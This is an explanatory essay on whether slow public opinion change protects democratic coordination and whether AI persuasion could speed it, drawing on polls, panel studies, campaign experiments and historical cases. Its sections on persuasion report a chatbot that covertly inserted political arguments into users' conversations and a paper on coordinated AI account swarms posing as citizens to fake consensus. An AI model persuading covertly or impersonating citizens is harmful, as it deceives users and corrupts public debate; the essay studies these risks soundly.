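# Whether slow opinion change protects democracy, and what happens if AI speeds it up

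## What is the worry about AI and fast opinion change?

Public opinion is the spread of views that a population holds on a question, such as whether to raise a tax or leave a union. It usually changes slowly. Researchers have begun to ask whether that slowness is useful in a democracy, because conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are good at changing people's minds. If these systems made opinion change quickly, parties, parliaments and courts would have to deal with a public that could reverse its views within months. Some researchers think this would be dangerous, some doubt that it can happen, and others hope that AI will help people reason together.

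Suppose a region is about to vote on leaving a larger country. A week before the vote, 55% of voters intend to vote No and 45% Yes. During that week, 10% of all voters switch from No to Yes, none switch the other way, and Yes wins by 55% to 45%. Has anything gone wrong?

The figures alone don't show whether the fast change was harmful. The government may have published accounts that made the union look worse than ministers had admitted, and voters drew the obvious conclusion. A slower public would then have voted on worse information. Or a forged document may have fooled the voters, and the No campaign had no time to expose it. Or the new Yes voters may have had decent reasons, but everyone else, including their neighbours, the parties and the civil service, had planned for a No, and nobody has prepared a currency. The distinctive worry is about this third case, because only here does the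 harm, if it is one, come from speed itself, whereas forgery is bad however fast opinion changes.

Scotland went through something similar before its 2014 independence referendum, without AI. The Herald reported that YouGov polls had No ahead by 61 to 39 at the beginning of August, 57 to 43 in the middle of the month and 53 to 47 at the start of September. On 7 September YouGov's president reported Yes ahead by 51 to 49 (Kellner 2014, *Scotland*). The leaders of the three main British parties responded with The Vow, a pledge of "extensive new powers" for the Scottish Parliament, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *What happened in September 2014?*. They signed it on 16 September, and two days later No won with 55.3% of the vote, according to the UK Parliament. The institutions arguably coped, but one could also say that party leaders made constitutional promises within nine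 days because of a two-point lead that may never have existed.

### The argument in four premises

The worry, set out as an argument, runs like this:

1. Public opinion normally changes slowly.
2. The slowness protects democratic coordination, that is, the ability of citizens and institutions to act together.
3. AI can remove the slowness.
4. Nothing else would do the same work once the slowness had gone.

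If all of these premises are true, AI threatens democratic coordination even when nobody lies. But the argument fails if any one of them is false, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Scotland is enough to show that public opinion doesn't always change slowly, but finding out whether it normally does requires polls repeated over many years and panels, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly.

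It is harder to test whether the slowness protects anything, because that is partly a question of political theory. A test would have to explain what a delay gives people time to do, then find cases where the lack of one did damage. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, calls friction "a pillar of democracy" because it tempers radical impulses and forces people to deliberate. But Gao also grants that some friction is bad, such as the language barriers that shut citizens out of political debate, and that machine translation helps democracy by removing them. So anyone who defends slowness has to explain which kinds are worth having.

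The claim that AI can make opinions change quickly has two parts. The first is that AI can change the opinions of individuals who talk to it, which experiments can test directly. The second is that it can shift opinion across whole populations, and testing this requires field studies and models of how opinions spread.

Institutions might protect democracy even if AI sped up opinion change. Fixed election dates, second chambers, supermajority rules and compulsory waiting periods all slow down decisions, however fast opinion changes. If these safeguards are enough, the public could change its mind every week with little effect.

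The premises also depend on one another, because the reason opinion changes slowly affects whether AI can speed it up. In the economic model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), public preferences are "sticky and costly to alter", which limits what elites can do with them, and cheaper persuasion loosens that limit. If opinion changes slowly because most people don't follow politics closely, cheaper persuasion has much less effect, since the messages don't reach them.

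### What changes when opinion changes

Collective belief is the distribution of opinions on a question across a population. In an office of 100 people where 60 want to move to a new building and 40 want to stay, the collective belief is that 60–40 split. Second-order belief is what a person thinks other people believe. If each of the 60 thinks most colleagues want to stay, they may all keep quiet, and the office stays where it is even though most people want to move.

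Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says it aloud. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but now they all know that they all know, and they could go for coffee together. A published poll works a little like that remark. Kellner listed momentum among the factors that could help Yes, because voters who saw the surge might want to join it.

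Inertia and stubbornness both hold an opinion in place and are easy to confuse. Inertia is slow updating, which delays a change of opinion but doesn't by itself alter where the opinion ends up. Stubbornness does alter the end point, because it is the lasting weight a person gives to their original opinion. Suppose Anna rates a proposal at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, while all her friends rate it at 80 and stay there. If she has only inertia and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week, she moves to 26 after one week, 31.4 after two, and close to 80 after about five months. If she is stubborn and permanently gives her original opinion half the weight, she settles at 50 (half of 20 plus half of 80), however long her friends talk.

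If AI removes Anna's inertia, she still arrives at 80, only sooner. If it reduces her stubbornness, cutting the weight of her original opinion from a half to a quarter, she settles at 65 instead of 50. The four-premise argument is mostly about the first effect, how fast opinions change. Some of the mathematical work, such as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), instead includes stubbornness in its equations and studies the long-run average.

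A change in an individual's opinion is also different from a change in the population total. YouGov could measure both in Scotland because almost 500 of the 1,063 people in its early-September poll had answered one of its surveys earlier in the year. Among them, Yes had gained 35 supporters and lost 8, while No had gained 13 and lost 21. So 43 people had moved to or from Yes, for a net gain of 27. If the gains and losses had been equal, the total would have stayed the same even though dozens of people had changed their minds. The total can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older voters die and younger ones join the roll.

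To judge a fast change in overall opinion, we also need to know its size, its direction and whether it can be undone. In Scotland, support for Yes rose nine points in about four weeks, measured from No's long-standing average lead of 58 to 42. Most groups moved towards Yes, though 93% of Conservative voters still planned to vote No. Eleven days after the poll that put Yes on 51%, Yes took 44.7% of the vote. Either some voters changed back or the poll had overstated the surge, and we can't tell which from these figures. Kellner had cited Quebec's 1995 referendum on leaving Canada as a precedent. The final polls there pointed to a 53–47 win for Yes, but Quebec voted by 50.6% to 49.4% to stay because, in his view, some voters "pulled back from the brink". Voters can change their minds until the day of the vote, but secession is much harder to reverse, so a quick swing matters most just before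 a decision of that sort.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of what researchers know about AI and opinion comes from experiments with a common design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, or to a control conversation with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically took 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again.

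Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end comes from the conversations rather than from who was in which group. People often give a slightly different answer the second time, whatever happened in between, and the control conversation lets us subtract that change. If the persuaded group goes from 40 to 52 and the control group from 40 to 43, the effect is 9 percentage points (steps on the 0 to 100 scale), not 12. In the real experiment, elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a big international tournament, had an effect of 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data well) from 6.8 to 9.7. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger.

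An effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points or that a few people moved much further, so it does not show that 9% of people changed sides. The choice of scale can also make one correct figure sound far more alarming than another. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued with people about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by about half a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers measured only whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the same conversations had an effect of 21 percentage points.

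That 21 is also not a forecast of an election swing. The chatbot argued against whatever view each participant already held, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If the two groups had been the same size and moved equally far, overall support would not have changed.

Two other things to look for are persistence and exposure. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement, so an effect of 10 points that shrinks to 3 a month later has a persistence of 30%. Exposure is whether, how often and for how long people meet a persuasive message. Researchers usually pay people to sit through the conversation, which gives them more exposure than they would otherwise get. Velez and colleagues also let people use a chatbot for everyday purposes over eight weeks while it covertly inserted its arguments whenever the conversation allowed. Four in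 ten users never met an argument, and the effect was about 1 point on the same measure that had earlier shown an effect of 21 points. Even this field experiment treated people one at a time, included no rival chatbot arguing back, and didn't measure what people later told their friends.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An experiment of this kind counts any shift in opinion, whatever method the persuader used, but the method matters a good deal when judging harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define both in more detail. They call AI output rationally persuasive when it is likely to influence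 people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's own decision-making. They add that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session.

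Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. One influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence. But guilt trips and nagging are visible, and most people would call them manipulative. Accurate information can also be a problem if someone has picked it to steer the reader. The covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues is hard to classify because users could examine its arguments but not the secret instruction behind them. It is hard to call that clean persuasion, since a user who knew of the instruction would surely have read the arguments differently.

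Speed makes it even harder for people to check the reasons an AI gives them. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Participants could have checked these in principle, but hardly anyone can check that many in a quarter of an hour. Their sense that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

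### Who expects what

Most of those who expect AI to destabilise opinion worry about its effects on whole populations more than about single conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes large groups of coordinated AI accounts that pose as independent citizens and fabricate a consensus. They target people's beliefs about what their peers think, because people adjust their own views in response. The paper presents these harms as dependent on how platforms and governments behave. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that AI agents make it feasible to steer a population's beliefs deliberately. In its simulation, 80 AI agents argued against the majority among 200 simulated people, and the opposing share rose by between half a point and 33 points, depending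 on the topic. The simulated people were also language models, so this is weak evidence about human beings. The security researcher Schneier makes a more general argument in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, that a large enough change in speed or scale can become a change in kind, as happened when computers began trading shares.

The sceptics accept that AI can persuade people but doubt that it will reach enough of them for long enough. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durable change in mass opinion will remain difficult. Simon also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. These sceptics dispute that AI can speed up opinion change, but leave open whether slow change was good.

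Others see AI as a help to public reasoning. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, pairs each danger with an opportunity, such as AI that drafts statements people with differing views can endorse. The camps overlap, since Summerfield also signed the warning about swarms and worked on the experiment with the debaters. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using AI to show people an accurate picture of how opinion is distributed. Those who had wrongly thought they were alone in their view could then quickly start to act together. In the office of 100, the 60 who want to move would find one another in an afternoon without any of them changing their mind about the building.

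## How slowly does public opinion change without AI, and why?

Much of what we know about how fast public opinion changes comes from American survey questions that pollsters asked more than once in identical words. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) summarises results from 1,128 such questions about policy, asked between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of the questions, opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error (the luck of whom a pollster interviews). The other questions produced 556 significant changes, of which 44% were smaller than 10 points. Only 13% were changes of 20 or 30 points, and those usually took many years.

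Opinion also rarely went back and forth. Pollsters had asked 173 of the questions often enough to reveal a fluctuation, such as a significant rise and a significant fall within two years. Page and Shapiro found fluctuations in 31 of them.

Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objected that a fixed threshold of 6 points doesn't account for how many people each survey interviewed or how evenly opinion was split. In a large survey, or on a question where 90% of people agree, a change of 3 or 4 points may well be real. So opinion probably changed on some of the questions that Page and Shapiro counted as stable. But those changes were all smaller than 6 points, so public opinion still seems to change slowly.

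Public opinion can still change quickly in response to events. Page and Shapiro traced nearly all of the 556 changes to wars, recessions, gradual social change or new information. They also studied 80 questions that pollsters had repeated within weeks or months, and most of the change followed what television news had broadcast between the polls. This suggests that opinion changes slowly partly because, in most months, nothing happens that would give people a reason to change their minds about an issue such as farm subsidies.

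### Do individuals change their minds?

Overall opinion can stay stable while many people change their minds in opposite directions, as the Scottish panel showed. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for such individual changes in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They used panels from between 2006 and 2014, in which the same people answered three times, about two years apart.

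Suppose Ben opposes a policy in the first interview and supports it in the second. What will he answer in the third? If he has really changed his mind, his second answer is his new starting point and predicts the third better than his first answer does. But he may have a settled view and have strayed from it briefly, because of something in the news or because he misread the question. In that case the first two answers are equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation:

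predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are overall, and φ measures lasting change. A φ of 0.5 means people return to settled views, and a φ close to 1 means their changes last.

They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of 183 questions, and most of the estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, one question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. In fact 147 did, and the extra 18 people were less than 1% of the sample. The evidence did not point to lasting change in more than 5% of people on any question. *A Model-Based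 Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same questions with a different statistical model, taking each panel separately. Settled views fitted the data better in 71% of the 536 cases, and lasting change fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

The equation's φ doesn't capture an event that pushes everybody the same distance in the same direction, because the constant absorbs the shift. The later model allows for such shifts, but a version with no change in average opinion still fitted 83% of the cases acceptably. Four years is also a short time over which to measure change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer-running panels, argues that adults go on changing after major life transitions. According to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in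 Personal Culture*, researchers reached different conclusions partly because they asked whether people change rather than how much.

If Kiley and Vaisey are broadly right, opinion stays in place mostly because of stubbornness rather than inertia. Anna, who had inertia, kept each week's shift in opinion, but the people in these panels mostly drift back to where they started. Making them update faster wouldn't help a persuader much, because they would also return to their old views faster.

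Public opinion changes partly through generational replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and the same number turn 18, and that 70% of those who die support a policy, against 30% of the newcomers. Support falls by 0.8 points a year, or about 8 points in a decade, without anyone changing their mind. Kiley and Vaisey give the example of laws against interracial marriage, which over 40% of American adults supported in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. But on some questions about gay rights, adults do seem to have changed their minds during the study.

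AI can't speed up generational replacement, but it could influence what each new generation believes. Kiley and Vaisey found that on several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, lasting change occurred only among people aged 30 or younger. A chatbot that shaped teenagers' views could shift public opinion a long way, though the full effect would take decades.

### What campaigns manage to change

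Political campaigns spend a lot of money trying to change minds quickly. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, most of which compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. Their best guess from the existing studies was that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The highest estimate they thought defensible was 1 in 175.

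Campaigns had larger effects when they started early, but the effects didn't last. One television campaign shifted opinion by about 5 points and one mail campaign by about 3 when researchers measured immediately, but both effects had disappeared by a later survey. Campaigns also had larger effects on ballot measures, about 3 points on average, where voters had no party label to follow. A referendum on secession has no party labels either, so campaigns may sway it more easily than a general election, although voters have usually thought much more about secession than about a local tax.

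*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how fast the effects of advertising fade. In the 2000 US presidential election the half-life was about four days, so a 4-point effect would shrink to about 2 points after four days and 1 after eight. A small part of the effect lasted at least six weeks. In races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one or two days.

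Fading matters much less if the messages never stop. If each day's advertising added 1 point, and half of any effect faded every four days, the total would climb to about 6 points and stay there until the advertising ended. Hill and colleagues similarly argue that wartime propaganda and constant party conflict can sustain short-lived effects for years. The effects of real messages may not add up this way. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people, found that three messages about climate change were no more persuasive than one, but their effect lasted longer. After a week, 83% of it remained, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks that advantage had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. AI makes it cheap to send messages constantly, so evidence that single messages fade is less reassuring than it looks.

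In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested the effect of a whole flow of messages by removing all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week on Facebook. Among more than 60,000 participants, removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Donald Trump. But the parties had shown their ads mainly to their own supporters, and nearly half of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a flow of messages aimed at changing opponents' minds.

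### What holds opinion in place

The most obvious reason public opinion changes slowly is that attention is limited. A message can't persuade people who never encounter it, and many users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot never did. But limited attention can't be the only reason, because Kalla and Broockman's canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still had almost no effect close to the election. How hard people think about a message also matters. Hill and colleagues argue that most people form opinions from whatever they happen to remember, so the opinion fades with the memory. A minority weigh each argument as they hear it and remember their conclusion. Psychologists have made persuasion last longer by, among other things, getting people to write out their reactions to a message. People do something similar when they argue with a chatbot, so AI could plausibly make persuasion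 last longer for those who have that conversation, but it would do little for people who never start one.

People might hold strong prior attitudes out of loyalty, or because they already know a lot about the subject. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Messages persuaded voters more when they were about less familiar candidates, and when they contained more information. We would expect both results if people weigh new information against what they already know. An AI system that produces dozens of relevant facts in a conversation might therefore persuade even fairly committed people. It has least to add on subjects people have heard about for years, such as a well-known president.

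People also discount sources they distrust, so AI's influence could depend on whether people trust it. Page and Shapiro found that statements by commentators and supposedly non-partisan experts were associated with very large changes in opinion. Chatbots might have similar influence if people came to see them as neutral experts, but they could just as easily lose it after a scandal over covert persuasion. Nobody knows yet which is more likely.

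Relying on a party saves voters from working out every question for themselves. Kalla and Broockman think this explains much of the difference between general elections and ballot measures, and chatbots can't remove party labels from ballots. Friends seem to stabilize people's habits more than their private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey found that people who started going to church or to bars tended to keep going, probably because people they met there expected to see them again. AI could weaken friends' influence if people took their political questions to chatbots instead, or if fake accounts passed for friends.

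The idea that opposing campaigns cancel each other out can't explain Kalla and Broockman's results. The canvassers visited randomly chosen individuals, so the other side couldn't send extra replies only to them. If the visits had changed votes, comparing these voters with those who weren't visited would have shown it. Opposing messages probably matter earlier, because most voters have already heard both cases by the time a canvasser knocks.

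AI might even strengthen this last brake on opinion change, since every side can use it. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which covers 617 ads from 51 American campaigns, some ads were slightly but meaningfully more persuasive than others. Campaigns that can write and test thousands of ads cheaply will find better ones, but so will their opponents. The brake would weaken if one company or government controlled the chatbots that most people used.

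### When opinion moved fast

Public opinion on joining NATO changed very quickly in Finland and Sweden in 2022, after both countries had stayed out of the military alliance for decades. Two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, only 20% of Finns wanted to join, according to Reuters' *Majority of Finns now want to join NATO* (2022). Polls for the broadcaster Yle then found 53% in favour in February, 62% in March and 76% in May, according to BRINK's *Finland’s Support for NATO Soars*. In Sweden, support rose from 29% in 2021 to 64% in 2022 in the University of Gothenburg SOM Institute's annual autumn survey, according to Jansson and Lundin's *Opinion on NATO* (2024). Bjereld and Oscarsson's *Jordskred i svensk Nato-opinion efter Rysslands invasion av Ukraina* (2023) calls this the largest and fastest opinion shift ever measured in Swedish political history.

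Swedish opinion moved quickly toward joining NATO in 2022, but the government didn't simply follow the polls. Bloomberg's *Swedish Poll Shows Majority Backs Joining NATO for First Time* (2022) put support at 51% in early March, up from 42% in January, while Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson rejected calls to join and warned against sudden policy shifts. By April the government was reviewing its security policy and her party was debating whether to drop its long-standing opposition, according to Cyprus Mail's *Growing majority of Swedes back joining NATO, opinion poll shows* (2022). Sweden applied on 18 May, with support at 58% in a poll cited in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *In Major Shift, Swedish Public Supports NATO Membership*. The almost eleven weeks between the first majority and the application were a short time for such a big change of policy, but enough for a review and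 a party debate.

In Finland, the public led the move towards NATO membership. Tiilikainen, in *Finlands väg till Nato*, describes parties changing course under heavy pressure from civil society, which is exceptional in a country with a strong belief in authority in foreign policy. In March 2022, 48% of Finns would have supported membership even if their leaders had not, according to EVA's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns* (2022). Weckman, in *The formation of security policy attitudes in Finland*, thinks the country might never have joined without the shift in opinion. Even if the polls rushed the politicians, voters still supported membership a year after the invasion, when 82% said they would vote for it in a referendum (EVA, 2023).

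The Finnish government also had a plan of sorts, having long kept NATO membership open as an "option" (The Japan Times, 2022). Everybody had watched the same invasion, so Finns could easily guess why their neighbours had changed their minds. Forsberg, in *Finland and Sweden's Move to NATO*, thinks the change would have been unlikely without a full-scale war and Russia's demand that NATO stop admitting members. Millions of separate conversations with chatbots would give people no such shared reason. The Nordic case is therefore good evidence that fast change can be harmless, but weaker evidence that change driven by AI would be harmless.

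Support for leaders and for military action can also surge in a crisis. Page and Shapiro exclude presidents' popularity from their claim that opinion is stable, and observe that support for a military response tends to rise after reports of an attack on American forces. In the Tonkin Gulf affair of 1964, one of their examples of official deception, the US government reported an attack on its ships off Vietnam that had probably never happened, and Congress authorised the use of force within days. A delay might have helped by giving journalists and members of Congress time to check the story. But the deception and the speed of Congress were mostly to blame, and slower public opinion alone wouldn't have fixed either.

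The first premise, that public opinion normally changes slowly, therefore holds for most policy questions in ordinary times. It fails when a dramatic event gives everyone a reason to reconsider, and it is weaker for ballot measures and unfamiliar candidates. Opinion seems to change slowly more because people return to their settled views than because they take a long time to respond. To make opinion change quickly, AI would have to change those settled views or keep up the pressure on them for as long as the effect was meant to last.

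## Why might democratic coordination depend on slow opinion change?

Public opinion on most policies changes slowly in ordinary times. That alone doesn't show that slow change helps democracy, but it might help in three ways. It could give people time to notice their own mistakes. It could also make it easier for citizens to predict how others will react, which they need to do to defend their rights together. Finally, laws, budgets and treaties take months or years, so an opinion has to last at least that long to be much use as a guide.

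### Time to notice a mistake

Madison, in *The Federalist 63* (1788), defended the proposed United States Senate partly as a protection for the people "against their own temporary errors and delusions". He argued that the public, stirred by passion or the hope of unfair gain, or misled by self-interested people, might demand measures it would later regret. His example was Athens, which sentenced citizens to drink hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. A small, respected body whose members served for six years could delay a decision until people had calmed down and learned the truth.

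The argument for delay is strongest when a decision is hard to undo, such as an execution. Delaying a bad tax prevents much less harm if parliament can repeal it next spring. The argument also holds only if the public corrects its mistakes fairly soon and delaying good decisions doesn't do too much harm.

Madison put the delay in the Senate because he expected opinion to move quickly. Slow opinion change is a less reliable protection, because it delays the correction as well as the mistake. Suppose a false rumour about a politician pulls people from 20 towards 80 on a scale of distrust. After ten weeks a newspaper disproves it, and they start moving back towards 20. Anna, from the earlier example, closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week, and her brother closes half. Three weeks into the rumour, Anna is at 36 and her brother at 72.5, so an election that week would go better with voters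 like Anna. But three weeks after the newspaper's report, Anna is still at 48, while her brother is down to 27. Madison made a similar point about large countries, where he agreed that violent passions spread less easily but added that people might also stay misled for longer.

Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), also wanted people to wait until the excitement had died down before they judged a new political order. He further argued that governing well takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, so people should hesitate to pull down an institution that has served its purpose for generations. On this view, inherited opinions may preserve lessons that nobody remembers learning. For example, a village may have always banned building on a meadow that last flooded seriously 150 years ago, though nobody can now explain the rule. A newcomer who argues well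 could persuade the villagers to drop it in an evening, and a chatbot could do the same in a thousand villages at once. However, the rule might instead have come from a family that wanted to protect its view over the meadow.

### Citizens who need to predict one another

A ruler who controls the army can ignore a constitution. Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that democracy is stable only if rulers find it in their own interest to respect its limits. This depends on citizens, who have to coordinate to defend their rights. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) begins with the simplest possible society, which has one ruler and two citizens.

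Suppose a ruler tries to seize property worth 3 from each of two citizens, and resisting costs 1. If both resist, the ruler backs down and they keep their property. If only one resists, that citizen pays the cost and loses the property anyway. A citizen who thinks the other will resist with probability p therefore gains 3p − 1 on average by resisting, which is worthwhile only if p is above one third. If both citizens put the chance at 60%, both resist, and a ruler who expects this won't attempt the seizure. If only their second-order beliefs change, and both now put the chance at 30%, neither resists, even though they resent the seizure as much as before.

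A ruler can make resistance even harder by robbing one citizen and sharing the proceeds with another. Weingast says asymmetries between citizens are hard to resolve without some central coordination. Citizens can coordinate more easily if they agree in advance on what counts as a breach, and *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists publicly clear limits on rulers among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) models citizens who struggle to act together because they judge the government by private evidence, such as how well they are doing themselves. A cancelled election is easier to respond to because everyone sees it on the same day.

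Fast opinion change could damage coordination by making people's estimates of one another's views unreliable. Suppose support for the rule "no government may postpone an election" has swung between 50% and 80% over the past year. Anyone deciding whether to join a protest against a postponement has to guess how much support the rule has this week. If opinion changes slowly, their impression of their neighbours from last year is still roughly right. This seems to be the best argument for slow opinion change, but it applies mainly to opinions about democratic rules.

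On ordinary policy, slow opinion change might even weaken democracy. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* summarises the political scientist Przeworski's explanation that losers accept defeat because the rules are predictable but future results aren't, so they may win next time. A party stuck at 40% in a country where hardly anyone changes their mind has much less reason to wait for the next election.

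Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, draw a similar line between rules and policies. They use "common political knowledge" for what people in a society broadly agree on, such as how elections work and that votes count. "Contested political knowledge" covers what they disagree about, such as taxes and regulation. Democracies benefit from disagreement about policy, because rival parties propose different solutions and have to persuade voters. But they suffer when people start to dispute election results or the accuracy of a census. In their longer paper, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), they add that democracies are vulnerable to "flooding", in which an attacker fills public debate with so much material that people can no longer tell who the political actors are or how much support they have. This could work even if nobody's opinion about policy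 changed.

Fast changes in what people know about one another can also help them resist a ruler. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government made everyone support it in public, so citizens couldn't tell how many others hated it. According to Farrell and Schneier, Facebook made it easier to find out, and after an initial incident citizens rapidly organised mass demonstrations.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much coordination explains. Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the crown had to accept firmer limits on its power. Narizny (2019), in *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, rejects the view that clever institutions solved a coordination problem there. He credits the rise of landowners whose income didn't depend on royal favour and who therefore wanted equal rights and open markets. If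 he is right, limits on government may depend more on who can defy it without losing their income than on what citizens expect of one another, and fast opinion change would threaten those limits less.

### Laws take longer than campaigns

Madison also pointed out that some goals require a long series of connected measures that take effect gradually. He compared an assembly with a very short term to a tenant on a one-year lease, who can't fairly be held responsible for improvements that take six years.

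Public support can have too short a term as well. Suppose that 46% of voters favour a law that would make landlords insulate their buildings. A campaign adds 10 percentage points and then stops, and half of the remaining gain disappears every four months. After t months,

support = 46 + 10 × (1/2)^(t/4)

Support starts at 56% and falls to about 52% after three months, when parliament passes the law. The majority disappears after about 5.3 months, when the gain has shrunk to 4 points. If the law takes effect after a year, only 47% of voters want it by then. The next parliament may well repeal it, which would leave landlords who ignored the law better off than those who wasted money insulating early.

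The trouble arises because support fades, not because the campaign won people over quickly. Whether fading causes trouble also depends on parliament's timetable. With the four-day half-life that Hill and colleagues estimated for presidential advertising, the majority would last 5.3 days, and parliament wouldn't have time to pass anything. With a half-life of four years, it would last 5.3 years, longer than most parliamentary terms. The difficult cases are in between, when support lasts long enough to pass a law but not long enough to keep it. A referendum is riskier because it needs a majority on only one day.

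Governments and voters also react to each other repeatedly. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat until the room is warm enough:

change in demand for more = change in preferred level − change in actual policy

Suppose the public wants the government to spend 100 on defence, but it spends 80, so people want 20 more. If the government raises spending to 95, they want only 5 more. A poll would show falling support for "more defence spending", though nobody has changed their mind about how much the country should spend.

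Wlezien tested this on American surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". After allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, he found that each 1% rise in the defence money Congress approved lowered net support by 2.7 points. Opinion also influenced budgets. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, related representatives' votes on defence in the first year of Ronald Reagan's military buildup to what their constituents had wanted during the 1980 campaign.

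The defence estimate is based on only 15 yearly observations. The effect was much weaker for social programmes, at 0.18 points, and the model fitted poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. However, Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that people wanted less additional spending on education or welfare as their state spent more, although the response depended on how prominent the issue was.

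The thermostatic response doesn't seem to depend on slow opinion change. Most of the public's reaction to a defence budget already appeared in December polls, just after Congress had made its decision, so people were responding to the decision rather than to the spending that followed. This was probably useful. If the public had waited for the money to arrive, it would have kept demanding more while increases were already on the way, and the government would have overshot. Wlezien attributes the swings in American opinion, in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s, to policymakers only partly following what the public wanted. If they had followed it closely, opinion would have settled quickly.

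The thermostat depends on the public knowing what the government is doing. Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports Soroka and Wlezien's finding that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading. Fast persuasion could disrupt the thermostat if it kept changing how much spending people wanted for reasons unrelated to policy. The government would then set each budget to meet a demand that people had already dropped.

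### What slow opinion costs

Madison worried about temporary errors, but some errors last for generations. In 1972, five years after the Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage, a large minority of Americans still supported such laws. If couples had needed to wait for public opinion to change, many would have waited decades. The thermostat doesn't correct this kind of error, because it moves policy toward what people want, even when that is unjust. It may not even apply to such issues. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, find that it fits partisan issues, whereas opinion on "cultural shift" issues follows long-term trends as society's values change.

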